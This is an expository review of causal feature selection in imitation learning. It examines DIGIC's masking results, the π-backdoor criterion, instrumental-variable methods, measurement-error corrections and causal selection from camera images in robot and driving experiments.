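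Bica and colleagues train on two environments, one with a factor of 1 and the other with a factor of 2, and draw the test factors at random between −1 and 1. The design needs two environments so that a learner can compare them and work out which variable the expert uses. The expert's response to the rate of rotation is the same in both, but the apparent response to the copy of that rate is half as large in the second.

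DIGIC receives data from only one environment, where the identifier never changes. A constant has no covariance with any variable, including the action, so the identifier isn't a spurious feature in the usual sense. One line of code that drops constant columns would exclude it in all six tasks.

Unless Chen and colleagues added noise to them, the copies are exact, like the lane display in the previous section, and more data from the same domain cannot separate them from the originals. The constant and the copies each also make the covariance matrix non-invertible, so the program must be relying on a numerical fix, such as adding a small number to the diagonal.

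Chen and colleagues report how many added features the mask correctly excluded:

| Task | Rescaled copies excluded | Identifier excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0 of 1 | yes |
| Acrobot | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Lunar Lander | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Hopper | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Ant | 1 of 3 | yes |
| Half Cheetah | 4 of 5 | yes |
| Total | 6 of 16 | 6 of 6 |

They attribute the misses to the strong correlation between the copies and the true causes, which they call a limitation of the method. But if the correlation is perfect, the six correct exclusions also need explaining. Flipping a coin for each copy would exclude six or fewer of the 16 about 23% of the time, so the total is no better than chance.

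The method succeeded only on the walking robots. In the three simpler tasks, the mask excluded none of the seven copies, as would happen if it kept every input that varied. Scale may explain the difference. If a copy equals the original times a factor of $c$, the usual numerical fixes give it $c$ times the original's weight. A rule that drops small weights would then exclude copies with small factors and keep those with large ones, regardless of which inputs the expert used. Repeating the test with different factors in the training domain would show whether this happened.

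The table also leaves out the most important errors, which are original variables that the mask wrongly blocked. A mask that blocked every input would get a perfect score of 16 and 6, even though its policy would receive no information. If the mask dropped both a copy and its original in Half Cheetah, that would count as a success in the table even though the policy had lost a cause of the expert's actions. A useful table would have another column for the original variables that the mask kept. The correct mask is easy to define here, because the experts are trained networks that receive all of the original variables and none of the added ones.

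### What could explain the higher rewards?

In the three simpler tasks, removing the copies cannot explain any advantage, because the mask did not remove them. Removing the identifier might explain some of it. Suppose the identifier is 0 in the training domain and 1 in the new one. During training, the network's weights on the identifier have no effect, so they stay at their random starting values. In the new domain, they shift every unit in the first layer by a random amount. At the start of training, this shift is about as large as the one caused by changing a typical state variable by one unit. The shift would affect a cloned policy but not a DIGIC policy, though the line of code that drops constants would protect a cloned policy equally well.

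The copies can harm a cloned policy. Suppose the policy learns from a domain with a factor of 2 and uses the smallest weights that fit. It then puts 0.2 of the expert's weight on the original and 0.4 on the copy. In a domain with a new factor of $k$, its response is $0.2 + 0.4k$ times the expert's. For test factors between −1 and 1, the response is at most 60% of the expert's, and it has the wrong sign in a quarter of domains. Bica and colleagues found that cloning on a pole-balancing task got worse as they added more such features. Removing some of the copies may therefore have helped DIGIC's walking robots, regardless of why the mask excluded them.

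A mask can also improve a policy for reasons unrelated to causes. Any mask changes the input features, and Park and Levine note that the performance of cloned policies often depends heavily on these features, a dependence that more data does not necessarily reduce. If the mask varies from batch to batch, training also resembles dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any one of them.

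Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, a paper from a different team, ran a useful check on this. A simulated robot with two arms learned to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other. Six other cubes always lay in the same places during training and were missing in the test. The method trains a policy under randomly drawn masks, then searches for the mask that earns the most reward when the robot runs. This requires trying out policies, so the method does not work with fixed demonstrations alone, but the comparison is still informative:

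| Policy | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Trained with masks, random mask in use | 91% | 82% | 48% |
| Trained with masks, best mask in use | 88% | 84% | 82% |

A random mask accounts for 25 of the 59 percentage points gained on the full task and for nearly all of the gain in lifting, so the search for a good mask mattered mostly for the handover. With every feature switched on, the same network handed over the cube only 2% of the time. This doesn't show that the extra features were harmful, because training switched each feature off half the time and the network had almost never received a full input.

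DIGIC's reward curves have no comparison of this kind. Four inexpensive controls would help to explain them.

The most informative comparison would be with a policy cloned from the original state variables alone, which would show how much a perfect mask helps. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this design for a policy trained by reward. The task is to balance a pole on a cart, and the observation has four real state variables and eight added features that reveal the best action during training but become noise at test time. The causal policy is given only the four real variables, so the experiment does not test discovery, but it gives an upper limit for judging a discovery method.

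The second control would be a policy cloned from every feature except the identifier. If it matched DIGIC in Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, the causal part of the method would have contributed nothing there. The third would use random masks that keep as many features as DIGIC's. The fourth would replace DIGIC's discovery step with sparse regression, which predicts the action from all the features with a penalty on large weights. Sparse regression also sets many weights to zero but uses no causal theory, so this comparison would show whether the extra variables and the matrix inversion add anything.

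A fairer test would also need spurious features that are detectable in theory. The simplest change would be to add independent noise to each copy, at several noise levels. If the expert does not act too predictably, the tests should then separate the copies from the originals, and the earlier sample-size formula predicts roughly how much data they need. If DIGIC's success rate followed this prediction, that would be good evidence that its mask reflects conditional independence.

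### Causal selection in a driving simulator

Nobody appears to have repeated the DIGIC experiment independently. The closest comparison is an earlier driving study, *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021), which included one of the controls that DIGIC lacks. It aimed to keep driving policies learned by imitation from hitting other cars and from stopping and never starting again. The demonstrations were recorded from a rule-based autopilot in CARLA, a city driving simulator.

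Samsami and colleagues' system first compresses a bird's-eye image of the surrounding cars into 128 numbers. It then tests each number for Granger causality, meaning whether its past values improve the prediction of the car's future speed. Two passed. In the reconstructed images, varying one mainly moved the cars in front and behind, and varying the other changed the number of cars in front. A small network predicts the right speed from the last three values of each, and an existing planner chooses the path.

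Cutting 128 inputs to two may not have removed much information, because the compression method strongly pushes these inputs to carry as little information as possible, and many of them often carry none as a result.

The system attempted 100 trips in the town where it had learned and 100 in a second town. The error rate is the share of trips that ended in a collision or with the car stuck:

| System | First town | Second town |
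|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 65% | 74% |
| Planner that allows for its own uncertainty | 77% | 83% |
| Planner's path at constant speed | 71% | 71% |
| Speed predicted from all 128 numbers | 22% | 42% |
| Speed predicted from the two selected numbers | 20% | 38% |

Compared with the planner alone, the full system cut errors by 45 points in the first town and 36 in the second. Without causal selection, the cuts were still 43 and 32 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from having a separate speed predictor with a suitable input. The remaining differences of two and four points are within the margin of error, since the standard error of a difference between two sets of 100 trips is six or seven points. The planners were also weak baselines, since in the second town both did worse than a car that followed the planned path at constant speed and never reacted to traffic.

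Selection may have helped more when data was scarce. Samsami and colleagues adjusted both speed predictors to a third, more complex town using only 100 samples. The predictor with two inputs then had an error rate of 29%, compared with 38% for the one with 128. The theory predicts a benefit here because a predictor with fewer inputs has less to relearn. But if the comparison again used 100 trips, a gap of nine percentage points could be due to chance.

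The quality of the variables mattered much more than selecting among them. When Samsami and colleagues put less pressure on the compression, so that each number mixed several aspects of the scene, the system with causal selection failed on 81% of trips in the first town, mostly by standing still. It would have done far better with all 128 original numbers and no selection.

Samsami and colleagues left traffic lights out of the speed predictor's input. They reasoned that in busy towns another car is usually ahead near a light, so the light would add little information. The test then selected two variables that describe the cars ahead, and some of their apparent influence may come from the lights. A policy that stops for the car in front will usually stop at red lights too, but it has no input that would make it stop at one when it is first in line.

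## What if the expert acted on something that was not recorded?

Samsami and colleagues left the traffic lights out on purpose, but such omissions are usually unintentional. A driver may hear a siren, or a doctor may notice that a patient looks gray, and the log has no column for either. The proof that independence tests find the direct causes assumes that the expert never acts on unrecorded information. If the expert does, the method can select a feature that the expert ignored, even when every test result is correct.

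Suppose an expert steers a robot by its true heading, $H$, which nobody recorded. The recording does include a compass, $W$, which the expert never looks at. The wind deflects its needle by an amount $V$:

$$A = H + N_A, \qquad W = H + V.$$

The heading and the two disturbances are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The compass and the action then have a correlation of 0.5, which can be detected with 80% power from about 31 independent recordings. Only conditioning on the heading would remove this correlation, and the heading was not recorded, so a correct test keeps the compass. More data makes that result more certain. Adding a second compass with its own independent error would not help, because the tests would keep both.

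The covariance of compass and action is 1 and the variance of the compass is 2, so cloning produces the policy $0.5\,W$. In its home environment, this policy's mean squared distance from the expert's intended action, $H$, is 0.5, compared with 1 for a policy that ignores the compass and always outputs the average action. If the wind's mean shifts by 3, every action shifts by 1.5 and the cloned policy's squared error rises to $0.5 + 1.5^2 = 2.75$, while the other policy's error stays at 1. The two policies have equal error at a shift of about 1.4.

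A feature that the expert ignores can still be safe for the policy to use. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who responds only to car horns, in a recording without sound. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. A policy that receives all three positions can therefore match the driver perfectly, but without the side view no policy does better than chance. A test of each position given the others keeps all three because they carry information about the hidden cause, which is also why it keeps the compass. But the positions cause the horn, whereas the heading and the wind cause the compass reading. A change in the wind therefore breaks the compass reading's relationship to the hidden cause, but not the positions' relationship to the horn. The two cases can't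 be told apart from the list of selected features alone.

### Choosing safe features from a known graph

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) starts with an example of learning to drive from drone footage of highway traffic. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car ahead, which the driver also responds to. In a version with binary variables, the driver always acts correctly, but a policy that exactly reproduces the driver's recorded behavior given what the drone can see is right only half the time.

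Their remedy requires a causal graph that includes the hidden variables. In that graph, $\mathcal{G}$, one deletes every arrow that leaves the action $A$. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome $Y$ must then come from something other than the action's own effects. A set $Z$ of features recorded before the action is safe if it blocks all of these connections:

$$(Y \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid Z)\ \text{ in }\ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{A}},$$

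where $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{A}}$ is the graph with those arrows deleted. This is the π-backdoor criterion. Zhang and colleagues prove that the graph alone can guarantee a match with the expert's outcomes if and only if such a set exists. The matching policy is ordinary cloning with $Z$ as the input, because

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{z,a} P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(y \mid z, do(a)) = \sum_{z,a} P(z,a)\,P(y \mid z,a) = P(y).$$

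The criterion justifies the middle step, which replaces $do(a)$ with $a$. It doesn't require the policy's inputs to include everything the expert knew. A hidden cause is harmless if it affects the outcome only through the action. The tail light fails this condition because a slowing car ahead affects safety whatever the driver does, and no recorded feature blocks that connection.

The guarantee applies to the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. For the policy to match the expert elsewhere, $P(a \mid z)$ must also stay the same, which may fail if the hidden cause changes. As in Zuo and Wang's example, neither choice of features is best for every shift. If the robot's average heading shifts by 3 and the wind stays the same, the policy $0.5\,W$ is off by 1.5 on average, while the policy that ignores the compass is off by 3. Dropping the compass therefore assumes that the wind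 will change more than the heading.

### The criterion on one graph

Tagor and colleagues give an example small enough to solve exactly. A robot must reach a goal on the left or right of a junction by one of two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm conditions, and the sheltered one succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows 25% of the time, so the exposed route also succeeds 75% of the time. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The learner isn't given the heading, only a compass reading that the wind reverses.

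Let $S$ be the goal's side, and let $H$, $W$ and $V$ again be the heading, the compass and the wind. After deleting the arrow from the action to the outcome, two connections remain:

$$A \leftarrow S \to Y, \qquad A \leftarrow H \to W \leftarrow V \to Y.$$

Including $S$ blocks the first path. The second is already blocked because the compass is a common effect of the heading and the wind, but including the compass opens it, just as the brake light linked braking to the wiring fault. The set $\{S\}$ therefore passes and $\{S, W\}$ fails.

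An independence test would keep the compass. When it points to the exposed route, the expert takes that route 60% of the time, compared with 14% otherwise. The success rates show what this information costs:

| Policy | Wind blows 25% of the time | Wind blows 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone from the goal's side | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone from the goal's side and the compass | 72.1% | 51.7% |
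| Always the expert's likeliest action, given both | 68.8% | 39.6% |

The compass improves predictions of the expert but hurts performance even at home. The expert takes the exposed route a third of the time, with or without wind. The clone with the compass takes it 45% of the time in wind and 30% in calm, because the wind turns the needle toward the wrong route. Giving some demonstrations more weight would not help. Tagor and colleagues prove that following the compass is the best deterministic prediction in every situation the robot can observe, so it remains the best under any weighting.

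### Many actions in a row

When a task involves several actions, a mistake in an early action can make the expert's rule for a later one wrong. Kumor and colleagues illustrate this with two unrecorded coin flips. The expert's first action copies the first coin. A recorded signal then shows whether the coins differ, and the expert's second action copies the signal. The task is to make the two actions differ exactly when the second coin is heads, so the expert always succeeds. A clone can learn the second rule perfectly, but it has to guess the first action, so it succeeds only half the time.

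Their sequential π-backdoor criterion handles this by checking the actions from last to first. For action $A_i$, it uses a modified graph $\mathcal{G}'_i$ in which the policy has already replaced the expert at every later step. In this graph, the arrows into each later action $A_j$ come only from its chosen features, $Z_j$. The sets pass if, for every $i$, either

$$(A_i \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid Z_i)\ \text{ in }\ (\mathcal{G}'_i)_{\underline{A_i}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_i\ \text{is not an ancestor of}\ Y\ \text{in}\ \mathcal{G}'_i.$$

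The second condition covers an action when later actions make up for any mistake in it. A policy may therefore do better at a later step by ignoring its own earlier action, even if the expert took that action into account.

### The compass maze

Tagor and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A four-legged "ant" robot walks through changing gusts of wind. Its expert knows the direction of its torso, while the learner gets a compass that the wind disturbs. In the other mazes, a humanoid walks through seismic tremors, and the learner gets a vibration sensor instead of the body's true velocity. The disturbances follow a different distribution in the final test. The clones trained without the disturbed sensor are those whose decline in longer mazes the second section attributed to drift. The success rates add the comparison with ordinary cloning:

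| Maze | Expert | Clone without the sensor | Clone with the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The last row says little, because the expert itself rarely succeeded and each clone had only 100 attempts.

The clones without the sensor also received a window of earlier steps, up to ten for the ant, while the ordinary clones apparently received only the current observation. A second experiment, in the medium ant maze, helps to separate the effect of the sensor from that of the history, because it changed only the strength of the compass disturbance. The ordinary clone succeeded 47.7% of the time at 15% of full strength, 30.6% at half strength and never at 85%, while the clone without the compass stayed between 78% and 82%. The compass must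 therefore account for the ordinary clone's fall to zero, though the missing history may explain part of the gap between the clones at 15%.

The compass could help. At 15% strength, one of the other algorithms, which learns by trying to make its behavior indistinguishable from the expert's, succeeded 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. Tests under the training conditions did not reveal the danger, because the algorithms that practiced in the maze earned similar rewards there with and without the disturbed sensor.

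The criterion's guarantee does not strictly hold in these mazes, because the hidden torso direction affects both the expert's actions and what happens next. The results therefore support leaving out the disturbed sensor, but not the claim that the clone matched the expert, which it usually did not. Tagor and colleagues got closer to the expert with two stronger algorithms, which succeeded 90.7% and 84.3% of the time in the medium ant maze and 45.0% and 58.9% in the large one. But both algorithms trained by acting in the environment for up to two million steps, which is not possible with only fixed demonstrations.

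The researchers supplied the causal graph themselves, and they describe learning it from data as an open problem. An error in the graph can lead to choosing a wrong feature. For example, if they had not known that the wind affects the compass, the compass would have looked like a harmless extra reading of the robot's direction.

### Using the past as an instrument

Some hidden disturbances affect the recorded action without the expert intending it. Suppose a gust pushes a car sideways by $\varepsilon$ and also turns the steering wheel by $\varepsilon$. The driver steers by twice the distance from the middle of the lane, $s$, and $z$ is the part of that distance that was already predictable a few seconds earlier:

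$$s = z + \varepsilon, \qquad a = 2s + \varepsilon.$$

If $z$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance 1, cloning gives a slope of $\text{Cov}(a,s)/\text{Var}(s) = 5/2 = 2.5$. The clone steers 25% too hard because this slope includes the wind's push as well as the driver's response. The current gust does not affect the earlier position $z$, so dividing the action's covariance with $z$ by the distance's covariance with $z$ gives the driver's rule, $\text{Cov}(a,z)/\text{Cov}(s,z) = 2/1 = 2$. A variable used this way is called an instrument. It must influence the input, affect the action only through that input, and be unrelated to the hidden disturbance.

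Shao, Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, extend this idea to neural networks and to experts who also know something that the learner does not. Their example is airline pricing. The airline's experts know about seasonal demand, $u^o_t$, which is missing from the data. The recorded price also includes fluctuating operating costs, $u^\varepsilon_t$, which the experts did not know when they set the profit margin:

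$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t.$$

They assume that the cost disturbance has no connection with the one $k$ steps earlier. If $h_t$ is everything recorded up to the current state, the older history $h_{t-k}$ can then serve as the instrument. The policy $\pi_h$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0,$$

so its errors must average out to zero for every older history. The algorithm first learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones. It then trains the policy on the generated histories, which do not share the real history's accidental link to the current disturbance. The policy can still use the history to estimate the season.

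Shao and colleagues trained on 40 simulated trajectories of 500 steps. In the pricing task, their method earned the most reward, while ordinary cloning did little better than random actions, even with access to the history. Their method also did best with three simulated walking robots that had to follow a changing target speed known only to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer, and at 20 steps its performance was close to that of an older instrument method that does not account for what the expert knows. This happened because older histories are less informative about the present. In the linear case, an instrument with a tenth of the correlation with the current state needs about 100 times as many recordings for the same precision.

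The method's assumptions are demanding. The disturbance must add to the action, and Shao and colleagues warn that this makes the method a poor fit for health care. The user must also know $k$, or an upper limit on it, which data generally can't confirm. Finally, the past may affect the action only through the current state and the hidden variables. A driver who keeps braking partly out of habit violates this assumption, because the previous action directly affects the next one.

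Using the history to estimate what the expert knows also has a difficulty. Past actions in the recordings reveal some of what the expert knew, but when the policy is in control, the past actions are its own and add nothing about the season beyond what the states already show. The error bound that Shao and colleagues prove measures how well the history reveals the hidden information along the expert's trajectories, so it does not show how well the policy can infer that information from its own trajectories. The bound also still grows with the square of the number of steps.

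### Combining two imperfect measurements

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) covers an expert who acts on the current state and on a hidden condition that the demonstrations record only with error. Their method combines the noisy measurement with the previous state, which also carries information about the hidden condition.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to escalate treatment, based on blood pressure and on the true level of lactate, a sign of poor circulation. The log has only unreliable lactate readings. With invented numbers, patients who now have low blood pressure look like this:

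| Previous blood pressure | High lactate reading | Doctor escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56% | 58% |
| Low | 74% | 82% |

If the previous blood pressure doesn't influence the doctor directly, the 24-point difference in treatment must come from true lactate, as does the 18-point difference in readings. Each point of difference in readings therefore corresponds to $24/18 = 1.33$ points in treatment. Among all patients in the hospital, 38% have a high reading, which is 18 points lower than in the first row. If those patients all had low blood pressure but kept their own lactate levels, the doctor would escalate for $58 - 1.33 \times 18 = 34\%$ of them.

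That is the right answer. The invented doctor escalates for 90% of patients with high lactate and 10% of the others, and 30% of all patients have high lactate. The calculation never needed to know how often the readings were wrong. For a current state $s$ and previous state $Z$, Bo and Ghassami write the general version as

$$P(A^{(s)}) = P_{A \mid Z,s}\,\big(P_{W \mid Z,s}\big)^{-1} P_W,$$

where $A^{(s)}$ is the action the expert would take if someone set the current state to $s$, and $W$ is the noisy measurement. The policy then chooses the most frequent of these actions.

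The matrix has an inverse only if the measurement and the previous state each distinguish at least as many levels as the hidden condition has. The measurement's error must also be unrelated to the recorded states, and every hidden level must be able to occur with every current state.

Even when all of this holds, a hospital may not want the resulting policy. In the example, that policy would not escalate for low blood pressure, because 34% is less than half. But the doctor escalates for most patients who actually have low blood pressure, since many of them also have high lactate. A clone that escalates for all of them would agree with the doctor more often. Bo and Ghassami prove that such a clone has the lowest error of any deterministic policy with the same input, as long as nothing changes. Their method is therefore worth using only if the link between blood pressure and lactate may not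 hold, for instance in a hospital where a common drug lowers blood pressure harmlessly.

The method was tested on hourly intensive-care records from several hospitals. The records contain no treatments, so the test used a simulated doctor who chose one of three levels of support from five vital signs and an earlier lactate value. The method matched this doctor more often than two clones did, both when the test patients had longer stays and higher lactate and when the measurement error changed. The clone that used the noisy measurement got sharply worse when the error changed. This is encouraging evidence that the method is robust to changed sensors, but the simulated doctor follows the assumed model exactly, and a real one might not.

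### Could the data reveal that a cause is missing?

Some discovery algorithms allow for hidden variables, and the best known is Fast Causal Inference (FCI). Like the PC algorithm, FCI uses conditional independence tests to build a graph, but it can draw a two-headed arrow between variables that share a hidden cause. It can also leave one end of a link undecided when the test results fit more than one explanation.

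With only the compass and the action, FCI cannot distinguish the compass causing the action from a hidden cause of both, because a correlation of 0.5 fits either. It can if the wind is also recorded. In the opening example, the wind is uncorrelated with the action, but their partial correlation given the compass is −0.58. This pattern means that the compass is a common effect and does not cause the action. The action came later, so it did not cause the compass reading either, and the two must share a hidden cause. Detecting the partial correlation takes about 24 independent recordings.

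In this case the recorded wind also solves the problem, because subtracting it from the compass reading gives the heading exactly. A policy based on $W - V$ would therefore match the expert's intended action in any wind. This policy uses two features that the expert ignored, and a strict rule of keeping only direct causes would discard both.

Most recordings won't make a hidden cause this easy to detect. Suppose the expert also uses a recorded feature that has no connection with the compass. FCI then finds that both features have links pointing into the action, but it leaves the other ends undecided, so the compass could be a direct cause of the action or only share a hidden cause with it. This is still better than the result of the simpler method, which would report the compass as a direct cause without ruling out a hidden one. If the expert glances at the compass as well as relying on the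 true heading, even a recording of the wind no longer produces the warning pattern, because the wind now affects the action through the compass.

Getting this warning also means giving up some of the simplicity that made the original method attractive. FCI has to work out how the features affect one another, so it depends on the extra tests that Uhler and colleagues showed to be vulnerable to near-cancellations. If a test missed a weak link between the wind and the action, FCI would treat the two as independent and could give a false warning.

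A more practical check is to look for a recorded event that changed one feature and was unrelated to the expert's reasons for acting. Suppose a hospital recalibrated its lactate analyzer one night and the readings rose by 10%. If the doctors relied on those readings, their treatments should have changed too, and the date should not help predict the treatment once the reading is known. If the treatments did not change, the doctors were probably acting on something else, and a policy that relies on the readings will go wrong at the next recalibration.

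## Can direct causes be found in camera images?

The examples so far have had columns for variables such as lactate in the hospital log, the light, the distance or the compass, but a camera image has no such columns. At 256 by 256 pixels, it contains 196,608 numbers, and the meaning of each one changes as the camera moves. As a car approaches the junction, the same pixel may show the traffic light in one frame and the billboard in the next, so a fixed mask over pixels can't keep the light and block the billboard.

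Most policies first pass the image through a neural network and act on its internal values, called activations. A single activation can be entangled, meaning that it responds to both the target object and the background, so a mask has to keep both or drop both. Chen and colleagues had this problem with the two-armed robot that passed a cube from one arm to the other, because they applied their mask to the activations of an image network.

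### Two variables, mixed

Suppose a robot reaches for a block. Let $s_1$ be the block's position and $s_2$ the brightness of the tablecloth, which the expert ignores. They are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expert's action is $A = 2s_1 + N_A$. The image network outputs two activations:

$$z_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad z_2 = s_1 - s_2.$$

This mixing is invertible, with $s_1 = (z_1+z_2)/2$. The expert's rule becomes $A = z_1 + z_2 + N_A$, which fits every recorded frame exactly as well as the original. But each activation now carries information about the action that the other lacks, so a correct independence test keeps both.

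The table gives the mean squared distance from the expert's intended action, before and after someone lays a tablecloth that is brighter by 3:

| Policy's input | Same tablecloth | Brighter tablecloth |
|---|---|---|
| Block position | 0 | 0 |
| Both activations | 0 | 0 |
| First activation only | 2 | 11 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |

No mask over the two activations isolates the block's position. Keeping both is safe only while their weights are exactly equal, because then the tablecloth's effect cancels out. With weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the error is 0.04 at first and 0.4 after the tablecloth changes. Keeping only one activation is worse after the change than using no input at all.

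### Choosing the model with the fewest dependencies

*CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2026) proposes a way to undo the mixing using demonstrations alone. It works with world action models, which predict how a scene will develop and choose the robot's actions. Predicting the next image requires information about the tablecloth, but choosing the action does not.

Their theory describes each recorded moment by

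$$o = f(s), \qquad a = \pi(s, \eta),$$

where $o$ is the image, $s$ is a list of latent variables (the unrecorded quantities behind the image), $a$ is the action and $\eta$ is chance. The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so the image determines every latent variable. Only some of these variables affect the action, and Cheng and colleagues call the others nuisance variables. The learner has to estimate both the latent variables and the expert's rule, and many combinations of the two fit the same data.

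By Proposition 1, if a model fits the images and actions perfectly, each dimension of the action depends on at least as many latent variables in the model as it does in reality. It may depend on more, as when the rule used $z_1$ and $z_2$ instead of $s_1$ alone.

Theorem 1 adds a sparsity requirement. If the learned rule has no more dependencies in total than the true one, its pattern of dependencies is correct, except that the latent variables may be numbered differently.

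By Theorem 2, the latent variables that the learned rule uses are then an invertible function of the true causes and contain nothing else:

$$\hat s_{\text{used}} = h(s_{\text{causes}}).$$

This recovers the causes as a group but not individually. For example, one learned variable might be the block's position and another the sum of that position and the gripper's opening. That is enough for a policy, which needs the information in the causes but not their original form.

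The proofs compare the derivatives of the true and learned rules. Both rules give the same action, so by the chain rule the learned rule's derivatives equal the true rule's derivatives multiplied by an invertible matrix that describes the change of variables. Because this matrix is invertible, every true cause has a counterpart among the learned variables. Two further conditions ensure that each counterpart appears in the learned rule, which gives the minimum number of dependencies in Proposition 1. If the learned rule has exactly this many dependencies, it cannot also depend on a nuisance variable.

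Independence tests need a fixed list of features, so sparsity replaces them here. The tests keep one feature when the candidates are $s_1$ and $s_2$ but two when they are $z_1$ and $z_2$, although the recordings are the same. A sparsity criterion compares entire models and selects the one in which the action depends on fewer variables. In practice, the network learns its own features with a sparsity penalty on the action rule. The method needs no interventions and allows the causes to be correlated with the nuisance variables.

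### What the conditions exclude

The image must show everything the expert reacts to, so there can be no hidden causes of the kind described in the previous section. Objects that are usually visible can also be blocked from view. Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) found in *More Structure, Not More Capacity* that 72% of attempts at a simulated stacking task ended without a grasp, which they attribute to the robot's arm hiding the cube from one of the two cameras.

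The theory also assumes that every combination of latent values can occur, which rules out a billboard that always matches the light. Under this assumption, a perfectly fitted policy already ignores the tablecloth, as the policy with both activations did. Selection can therefore help only when data is limited or the fit is imperfect, as with ordinary features.

The two conditions on derivatives need more care. One requires the action's response to its causes to vary enough between situations. Cheng and colleagues point out that it fails for $a = s_1 + s_2$, where both variables are causes but the derivatives are the same everywhere. The other condition, which plays a role like that of faithfulness, rules out cancellations when the variables change. They call both conditions mild, but the ban on cancellations excludes more than coincidences. Take

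$$a = s_1 + s_2 + \tfrac12 \sin s_1 + \text{noise}.$$

The derivatives now vary as required. But a learner can replace $s_1$ with $\hat s_1 = s_1 + s_2 + \tfrac12 \sin s_1$ and keep $\hat s_2 = s_2$. This change of variables is invertible, and it makes the action depend on one latent variable instead of two. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because the new model violates the no-cancellation assumption. A learner that minimizes dependencies would still choose this model.

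This result doesn't harm imitation, because the new variable is the expert's intended action, which contains no information about the tablecloth. But the two causes can't be recovered from that variable, so the sparsest model can exclude the nuisance variables without recovering the whole block that Theorem 2 describes.

### A synthetic test with known causes

Cheng and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated data with 20 latent variables, four of which determine an eight-dimensional action. A network estimated 20 variables from 100 noisy observations, and a linear rule predicted the action from those estimates. They penalized the rule's weights and kept the four estimated variables with the largest weights.

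The four selected variables explained 99.6% of the variance in the true causes, as much as all 20 estimated variables together. Four variables chosen at random explained 55%. The selected four also contained almost no information about the nuisance variables beyond what the true causes contain. Setting the selected four to zero made the action error about 55 times as large, while setting the other 16 to zero made it 1.7 times as large.

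This success is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the simulation leaves out the difficult part: each latent variable has five observations of its own, so no observation mixes a cause with a nuisance variable. Even without the sparsity penalty, selecting the four largest weights explained 98.8% of the variance in the causes. The selection also used the true number of causes, which nobody would know for a real scene. The action is a linear function of its causes, so the simulation breaks the theory's condition that derivatives must vary. The causes are still easy to recover because eight action dimensions are more than enough to determine four variables.

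### From latent variables to image patches

For real images, Cheng and colleagues start from Cosmos 3, a pretrained world action model from Nvidia. It represents an image as tokens, which are lists of numbers that each belong to one patch. They add a router, which assigns each planned action a set of weights over the tokens of the image and the instruction. A penalty discourages weight outside the 32 largest:

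$$0.01\,\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} w_j\Big).$$

The model then adds the router's output to the information it already uses to choose the action. The original path from the whole image to the action remains, and the penalty doesn't apply to it, so the deployed policy can respond to the tablecloth even if the router never selects a token that shows it.

A policy that receives few tokens can also still depend on many latent variables, because image networks pass information between patches. *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies that receive image information only through a handful of visual tokens, sampled at locations that the imitation loss helps to choose. On the LIBERO benchmark of simulated household tasks, one policy succeeded 94.4% of the time with 256 tokens and 95.5% with four. In further tests, a single token did about as well as the full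 set. If one token can carry enough information for a whole task, selecting tokens is very different from selecting causes.

Still, the policy performed better with the router. On 17 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 100 attempts each, average success rose from 24% to 43%. Success rose on 13 tasks, most of all on moving an object from the sink to the counter (24% to 74%), and fell on four, including closing a toaster oven (51% to 37%). On LIBERO's 40 tasks, both versions did well, and the one with the router did better in all four task groups. A real Franka arm stacked cubes in more than half of 50 trials with the router and in fewer than half without it. With so few trials, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance.

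The baseline had neither the router nor the penalty, so the gains might come from the extra path to the action rather than from sparsity. A router without the penalty would have been a useful control. The baseline may also be unusually weak. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) reports 36% to 43% for three pretrained policies on 18 single-skill tasks, although those policies were trained differently and tested in other kitchens.

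Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the selected tokens matter. On the four kitchen tasks where their policy did best, they removed visual tokens without retraining it:

| Task | Full image | Selected tokens only | Same number of random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink to counter | 74% | 63% | 28% |
| Toaster to counter | 72% | 61% | 21% |
| Open drawer | 70% | 59% | 33% |
| Open stand mixer | 69% | 58% | 16% |
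| Average | 71.3% | 60.3% | 24.5% |

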